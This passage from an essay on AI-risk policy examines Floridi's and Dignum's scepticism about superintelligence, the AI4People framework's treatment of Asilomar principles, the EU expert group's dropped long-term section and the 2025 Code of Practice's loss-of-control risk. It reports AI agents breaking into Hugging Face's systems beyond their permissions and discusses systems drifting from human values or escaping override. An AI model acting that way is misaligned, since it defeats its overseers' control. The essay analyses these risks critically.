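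But speed is a single number that a camera can measure, whereas nobody can list in advance everything an agent must not do when it can write software, send messages and spend money. Dignum might answer that companies have ignored the research, and she does accuse them of going their own way with little concern for accountability. She may be right about that, but someone would still have to show that methods from the 1990s can constrain the agents of 2026.

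Dignum's claim about access has a more basic problem, because breaking into a system means gaining access that its owner did not grant. OpenAI gave its agents computing power, but Hugging Face never gave them access to its systems. Permissions protect people only as long as the agents cannot get round them, which depends on how capable the agents are. Dignum writes that the cause of such scenarios is "not the capability of the system" but carelessness and a lack of accountability. Capability is surely a cause too, since ELIZA could not have broken into anything with the same permissions and the same careless owners.

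Her argument is stronger on some of the specific disasters that journalists ask her about. She argues that AI could help to start a nuclear war only if a government connected it to the systems that detect or launch missiles and no longer left the decision to a person, which governments can choose not to do. She accepts that AI can make it easier to acquire the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and calls the risk "real and worth managing", but points out that the physical steps remain regulated and detectable. In both cases she identifies a point where people could intervene, which is more useful than saying that humanity is the problem.

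Floridi and Dignum agree about responsibility. Floridi told ISSNAF that a system that acts without understanding cannot answer for what it does, so the people who designed, bought and deployed it remain responsible. This seems right, and it matters because "the AI did it" is a tempting excuse. But who is responsible for a harm is a separate question from how the harm happens. Engineers are responsible when their bridge falls down, and they are also the people who most need to know how bridges fail. Dignum's remedy reflects this, since it requires someone to keep agents within enforced limits.

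### The rich-world distraction

Floridi also objects to the fear of superintelligence on moral grounds. In 2022 he wrote that he no longer found Singularitarianism funny, but "irresponsibly distracting". He called it a "rich-world preoccupation" of people who have lost sight of the evils that oppress everyone else, though COVID-19 had just reminded them of some. He insisted, against Musk, that climate change is "our biggest existential threat". He also thought it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while billions of people lacked basic services, citing UNICEF and World Health Organization figures for 2019: 2.2 billion people without safely managed drinking water, 4.2 billion without safely managed sanitation and 3 billion without basic handwashing facilities.

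These numbers are terrible, but they would be just as good a reason to stop worrying about biased credit scoring or to close every philosophy department. A society can attend to more than its largest present problem, and Floridi obviously thinks it should, since he has spent much of his career on the ethics of information. His moral criticism also depends on his claim that superintelligence is utterly implausible. If there were a serious chance of it, people without clean water would have as much to lose as people in California.

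Dignum compares like with like. In Thinking in Public she sets the "armageddon narrative" against harms that automated systems have already done:

- In the Netherlands, an automated risk system wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Many had a migration background. Some fell into debt or lost their homes, and the authorities took children into care.
- Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by averaging people's incomes, and sent out hundreds of thousands of unlawful notices. A Royal Commission found that it had caused serious harm, including deaths.
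- The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters on the basis of faulty accounting software that no one was willing to question.

None of these systems was anywhere near superintelligent, yet they harmed real people. Dignum says that talk of armageddon pushes such harms off the front page. Her examples are poor evidence for that part of the claim. The Dutch scandal brought down a government, and the Australian one led to a Royal Commission. Attention came far too late for the victims, but it is hard to blame the delay on talk of superintelligence, since the Post Office was prosecuting people years before Musk and Hawking gave their warnings.

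### Does the fear crowd out other concerns?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the fear distracts people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust their hypotheses to the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as the reproduction of bias, or described its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different kinds of risk.

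Reading headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks, but did not reduce their considerable worry about immediate harms such as bias. If Floridi were right about the public, that worry should have fallen. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. This second result matters because a few headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, which could have distracted people before the experiment began. If it had, one would expect them to arrive worrying mainly about extinction.

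Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, but not research funding, parliamentary time or the choices of newspaper editors. There is good reason to think these might behave differently, because a person can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about bias, whereas a research council that funds one project has to refuse another. The distraction argument could therefore hold for governments even if it is false for the public, and the experiments cannot settle whether it does.

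Floridi himself has offered some evidence about policy that counts against his claim that superintelligence is a distraction. He sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and told ISSNAF that its members spent their time on bias, accountability and data governance. "Nobody needed a rogue superintelligence to fill the agenda," he says. He means that real risks are enough to keep a committee busy. But the group did this work in the years after Musk, Hawking and Gates gave their warnings, and by his account those warnings did not displace present harms from its agenda. This is only one committee, and other bodies may have been more easily distracted.

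### What Floridi says now

The arrival of ChatGPT changed how Floridi describes what machines can do. In 2022 he wrote that no AI had ever cleared the "very low bar" of the Turing test. A year later, Floridi (2023) wrote in the magazine *Letras Libres* that large language models process text with extraordinary success, often in a way that cannot be distinguished from what humans would do. He still maintained that the models do not reason or understand, and that they are no step towards any science-fiction AI. He said the same about reasoning in a 2024 interview with Vilaça and Karasinski, *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*.

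Floridi's examples have since become more impressive. In 2022 he spoke of landing an aircraft and finding the best price for a fridge. In 2026 he told ISSNAF that systems diagnose, check legal documents, write sonnets and "do advanced maths", all without understanding anything. His 2025 book *La differenza fondamentale* makes the same argument, and its Spanish edition has the blunter title *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026), "This is not intelligence".

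He has also become less dismissive of fear. In 2016 his advice was to turn on the light and stop panicking about monsters. In November 2026, according to Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati”* (2026), he said that people should have a "good fear" of AI because it is an extremely powerful tool. This suggests something much more powerful than an abacus, although he would say that a tool can be powerful and have zero intelligence.

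Floridi has, however, become harsher towards people who warn of catastrophe. In 2022 he still liked to believe that a "sincere sense of apocalyptic urgency" often moved them. On 3 December 2026 the Brazilian institute Instituto Humanitas Unisinos published an interview with him in Portuguese, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026). The title is a quotation from Floridi, which continues with "interests and greed". He had already raised financial motives in 2022, when he warned against asking people whether something is possible when they have financial reasons to say yes. That is sensible advice, but a motive is only a reason to check a claim and cannot show that the claim is false. Companies that sell AI also have at least as much to gain from claims that it is safe.

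Floridi gave ISSNAF a more interesting explanation for the appeal of superintelligence. He said that two narratives dominate public discussion, one of AI as a panacea and the other of AI as an existential risk. In his view they "work as allies" because both assume that AI is an intelligence on its way to surpassing us. He says he argued this in a newspaper column in February 2020 and has not changed his mind. This fairly describes much publicity about AI, but as a criticism of the risk argument it has the same gap as the dishwasher example.

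Floridi is at least consistent, since he also distrusts alarm about the near term. When asked about a "jobs apocalypse", he cited Amazon, which had cut about 30,000 corporate roles and at first gave AI as the main reason. The company later said that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the cuts. The cuts affected roughly 10% of its office staff but under 2% of all its employees, and Floridi remarks that you can usually tell what a writer wanted to prove from which figure they chose. He expects AI to change the kind of work people do more than the amount.

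His policy advice has stayed much the same. In an interview with the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, Fontevecchia's *Luciano Floridi* (2026), he said that we should not try to halt AI, but should introduce it intelligently and critically. His priorities have also barely changed. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Floridi, 2024) names accountability, transparency, bias and privacy as fundamental issues that AI makes worse or changes. Two years later, he told Italpress that the "real fears" were who controls what, data, and the environmental impact, which had come first among his five tasks in 2016. Neither list includes AI systems behaving in ways their makers did not want.

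## How the 2018 framework handled capability caution

The AI4People framework is mostly about good and bad ways for people to use AI. The committee gave only half a sentence to AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. It also used "capability caution" in a heading, but readers have to look up the Asilomar AI Principles to learn what the phrase means.

### Four opportunities and the cost of fear

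Floridi and colleagues name four things that AI could do for people and pair each with a risk:

| Opportunity | Risk | Examples of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| People are freer to develop themselves | Human abilities lose their value | Skills go out of date too fast; doctors and pilots lose skills they need when AI fails |
| People can do more, better and faster | Nobody takes responsibility | Automated decisions about parole and credit |
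| Societies can achieve more, such as curing diseases | People lose control | People hand over decisions they should supervise, and can no longer correct errors |
| People can work together on problems such as climate change | People lose self-determination | Relentless nudging; people change their habits to suit the machines |

They attribute these risks to inadvertent overuse and deliberate misuse. Underuse, the opposite danger, can come from "fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns or excessive reaction", which may lead to clumsy regulation, too little investment, or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. *AI4People's Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Atomium-EISMD's summary of the paper, calls underuse the "overarching risk".

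This worry is reasonable, since a groundless scare can keep a patient from getting a better diagnosis. But the committee never says which concerns are misplaced. Its categories also all describe things people do with AI, so none of them fits well when a system does damage while people are using it for a sensible purpose, though "overuse" could be stretched to cover that case.

### How 47 principles became five

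The committee did not want to add another list of principles, so it compared six existing ones. These were the Asilomar list, the Montreal Declaration, the general principles of the engineers' association IEEE, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, five principles from a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and civil society groups.

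Together these gave 47 principles. The committee sorted them under the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence ("do good"), non-maleficence ("do no harm"), autonomy and justice. It added a fifth, explicability, which covers how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Floridi and colleagues say these five "capture the meaning of each of the 47 principles".

In a footnote, the committee says it left out Asilomar's five "research issues" because these concern the practicalities of AI development, and counted the other 18. Asilomar therefore supplied more than a third of the 47 principles. The 18 include all five "longer-term issues", so the committee counted principle 21, on catastrophic and existential risks. But the paper never mentions that principle or uses the words "existential", "catastrophic" or "superintelligence".

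Leaving out the research issues was also a significant loss. Principle 2 calls for funding to study how to make future AI systems robust and what values they should have. Principle 5 asks developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Floridi and colleagues assign such matters to "academia and industry", but other people may get hurt if companies cut corners.

### Asilomar's wording and the committee's

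The Future of Life Institute's wording is more specific than the committee's version of it:

| Asilomar principle | Original | In the 2018 framework |
|---|---|---|
| 18. AI Arms Race | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" | The threat of "an AI arms race" |
| 19. Capability Caution | Without consensus, "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" | The need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities" |
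| 20. Importance | Advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and needs matching care | Not mentioned |
| 21. Risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to expected impact, "especially" for catastrophic or existential risks | Not mentioned |
| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | "Strict safety and control measures" for systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves | The threat of "the recursive self-improvement of AI" |
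| 23. Common Good | Nobody should build superintelligence unless it serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits everyone | "Common good", as an aim for AI in general |

The section on non-maleficence mentions Asilomar Principles 18, 19 and 22 in a single sentence. The section begins with privacy, which five of the six lists include as a principle, and then turns to "avoiding the misuse of AI technologies in other ways". The sentence on the Asilomar principles comes next, as an example of warnings about misuse.

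Self-improvement is an odd example of misuse, and capability caution isn't an example of it at all, because Principle 19 is about what people should assume when they make plans. The committee's paraphrase omits both the "strong assumptions" and the lack of consensus that makes them unwise. The principle warns against being too sure that AI has an upper limit, but a reader who did not know the original could easily think that Asilomar wanted to keep AI below one. In his essays, Floridi does something close to what the principle warns against, since his argument needs an upper limit that he never locates.

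The claim that five principles capture all 47 therefore fails for at least capability caution. Someone could sincerely try to do no harm and still be certain that machines will never outthink people. The five principles cover Principle 21 slightly better, because extinction is obviously a harm. But they leave out its instruction to match the effort to the expected impact, which is the reason to plan for unlikely disasters.

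The paraphrase looks more like careless compression than an attempt to hide anything. The same sentence appears in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, a June 2018 draft by Cowls and Floridi that covers five lists and 44 principles. So Floridi had co-written the vaguer version of the warning before the full committee published it.

Floridi and Cowls (2019) shortened the warning further the next year in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They kept "capability caution" in the heading but cut the words about upper limits from the text below it, so that text no longer explains the heading. They also added Floridi's dishwasher example and wrote that taking such a machine to be thinking "smacks of superstition".

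### Frankenstein, his monster and the autopilot

After listing the warnings, Floridi and colleagues say it is unclear whether people should guard against "Frankenstein or his monster", meaning the developers or the technology. They answer that it need not be one or the other, and that the point is to prevent harm, "whether from the intent of humans or the unpredicted behaviour of machines".

That is a better answer than the one in Floridi's essays, where the serious risk is always people. The June draft had only "the behaviour of machines". Adding "unpredicted" was useful because the dangerous case is the one the designers did not foresee. But the committee's only example is mild, machines that unintentionally nudge people in undesirable directions. Floridi and Cowls dropped the sentence in 2019.

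The committee says more under autonomy, where it proposes a "decide-to-delegate" model in which people always keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They may hand a decision to a machine when there is an overriding reason, such as efficacy, but they must be able to take it back. The committee's example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and regain full control of the aeroplane.

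Taken literally, this rule would forbid anyone to build a machine that people could not overrule, including Good's ultraintelligent machine if it turned out not to be docile. The weakness is that the committee pictures people losing control by giving too much of it away. It writes that "we *willingly* cede" power to machines, and calls the idea that AI is beyond human understanding and control a "black box" mentality, as if the problem were mainly people's attitude.

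An autopilot does nothing to stop the pilot from switching it off. Hugging Face had not delegated anything to the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems, so it had no delegation to revoke. A right to overrule a machine is useful only if someone knows how to enforce it, and the framework leaves that problem to others.

### What the twenty recommendations cover

Several of the committee's twenty recommendations could help with severe risks, though it did not write them for that purpose:

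- **Recommendation 2** is to assess which tasks and decisions nobody should delegate to AI, taking account of public opinion and existing law.
- **Recommendation 3** is to check whether regulation can keep pace with technology, perhaps with key principles for "urgent and/or unanticipated problems".
- **Recommendation 6** calls for audits to find unwanted consequences, and for a "solidarity mechanism", possibly run with insurers, to deal with severe risks in industries that rely heavily on AI.
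- **Recommendation 9** is a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, on the model of the European Medicines Agency. The committee also wants monitoring after release, as there is for drugs.
- **Recommendation 10** is a European observatory to watch developments and issue guidelines.

The agency is the most promising of these. Medicines regulators examine drugs before they go on sale, and an AI regulator with the same powers could refuse to approve a dangerous system. The committee does not say whether its agency would have those powers. The agency would also struggle with a system that did harm during testing, before there was a product to approve.

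The solidarity mechanism is less useful against a catastrophe. Insurance depends on most policyholders being fine when one has a disaster, so it cannot work if everyone has the same disaster at once. Recommendation 7, on redress for people harmed by AI, has the same limit, because redress requires a surviving victim and a court or ombudsperson to hear the complaint.

The committee's recommendations omit much of what principles 21 and 22 call for. They include no funding for research on keeping advanced systems under control, no special rules for systems that improve themselves, and no planning for a catastrophe. The committee does propose public money for socially and environmentally beneficial AI, for research on public opinion, and for "lawfully de-regulated special zones" in which companies could test their systems. It says that protection by design is intrinsic to such zones, but gives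 no rules for containing the systems tested there.

### The expert group's quarrel

Less than a month after the framework came out, another European committee, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group (AI HLEG), tried to say more about long-term risk in draft ethics guidelines published on 18 December 2018. The guidelines adopted the framework's five principles and credited them to AI4People. They also included a section called "Potential longer-term concerns", which opened with a warning that the members had found it "highly controversial" and had not agreed on it.

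The section listed artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote explained that a self-improving system might drift away from human values even if its designers had carefully built them in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same across generations. The draft conceded that these still seemed very distant and might be very improbable, but argued that the possible harm was large enough to justify spending something on reducing the uncertainty. Principle 21 uses the same "better safe than sorry" reasoning, which Floridi mocks with his example of a wooden stake for vampires.

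The final guidelines, published in April 2019, dropped the section and kept only a footnote recording that some members saw superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks while "many others consider this unrealistic". Klöver and Fanta wrote in *No red lines*, a report based on interviews with members of the group, that Floridi and Virginia Dignum had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Floridi recalled in 2026 that the group's agenda had been full without a rogue superintelligence. If Klöver and Fanta are right, a very similar concern had been on the agenda and he helped to remove it.

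Their account may lean towards the losing side. The only member they quote on the deleted section is the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had helped to write it, and they do not name a source for the threat. Metzinger told them that the scenarios were very unlikely, but that this was no reason to ignore the scenarios. He complained in an op-ed that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed", as quoted by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), who had worked with him on text for the guidelines. He nevertheless thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

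Floridi defended the guidelines a month later in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. He cites Metzinger's op-ed among the criticisms and answers the complaints that the guidelines are too general and have no legal force. He does not discuss the missing section, but he writes that AI "should never be beta-tested on humans or the environment" and that society should not settle questions of control by trial and error. People who fear superintelligence would agree, since there might be no chance to recover from the first serious error.

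### Loss of control in the 2025 Code of Practice

By 2025 the EU had put a version of the deleted concern into its rules for the most capable models. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks:

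- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive use of AI in cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the code, locates the four risks in Appendix 1.4. According to CSET, a company must then estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether the level is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must take measures and repeat the process until it is. This comes close to principle 21's requirement that efforts be in proportion to expected impact. It also puts capability caution into practice, because a company that must always assess loss of control cannot simply assume that its model is too limited to cause it.

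The Commission treated loss of control as a serious possibility. In a press release that ASIS International quotes, it named "risks related to loss of control over the model" alongside the risk of making chemical and biological weapons easier to develop. However, a duty to assess a risk doesn't show that the risk is large, and losing control of a system need not lead to anything like human extinction.

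By then, some critics had the opposite complaint from Metzinger's. In a joint letter published by the digital-rights group CDT (2025), civil society organisations objected that a draft of the code included loss of control but left out other systemic risks. They feared that companies would misunderstand what their models could do and what the law required. The final code also directs companies to look for risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, but only the four risks above are on its compulsory list.

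The change came partly because risks once considered long-term began to seem closer. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) notes that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the critical breakthrough about three decades away, while many later estimates were under ten years. He proposes that people stop calling such risks "long-term". Häggström works mainly on AI safety and takes the short forecasts more seriously than Floridi would. But he is right about the label, since a framework meant to guide policy for ten years should cover anything with a fair chance of happening in that time.

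### Why the framework looked to the near term

Floridi and colleagues never say why they passed over principle 21. Some of their stated priorities could explain the omission, but that explanation is an inference.

The committee stated its fear that AI would be underused. That fear could explain much of how it handled capability caution if it thought that talk of existential risk frightened people away from useful AI, and "misplaced concerns" may refer to such talk. But its example was genetically modified crops, not superintelligence. Floridi used the crops again in his 2019 defence of the guidelines, warning of a backlash if companies innovated first and fixed problems later. On that view, taking severe risks seriously helps prevent underuse, so the fear could have led the committee either to play down such risks or to emphasise them.

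Floridi and colleagues set out to focus on what the six lists had in common and on noteworthy differences. In their account, only Asilomar raises self-improvement or the limits of AI. Their method still allowed the committee to give existential risk as much room as "solidarity", which it also found in only one list. Only the Commission's ethics advisers defended solidarity, such as social insurance, but the committee gave it a full sentence and a place in a heading, and echoed it in recommendation 6.

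The committee called its document "a European approach" and addressed many of its recommendations to national and EU policy makers. The expert group's draft shows that the Commission's own advisers were arguing about self-improving AI at almost the same time, which is evidence against the idea that officials wanted advice on liability and audits rather than on superintelligence. The 2025 code shows that European officials could eventually write rules on loss of control, though by then they had seen far more capable systems.

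Klöver and Fanta attribute the removal of the long-term section to two academics. Some readers will suspect company influence, because Facebook and Google were founding members of AI4People and, as Floridi and Cowls disclosed in 2019, had both supported Floridi's work. That suspicion has some basis in the expert group, where Klöver and Fanta say industry representatives got the term "red lines", for uses of AI that Europe should never allow, struck from the guidelines.

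The remaining explanation, the chair's views, is the most plausible, but it is inferred. Floridi had argued for years that superintelligence would never come, and a chair can influence what a committee discusses. The reported threat to withdraw strengthens this inference because it suggests that he and Dignum, who also sat on AI4People's committee, cared enough about the subject to risk a public break over it. But that threat concerned a different committee, and ten other members of AI4People's committee had to agree to the text.
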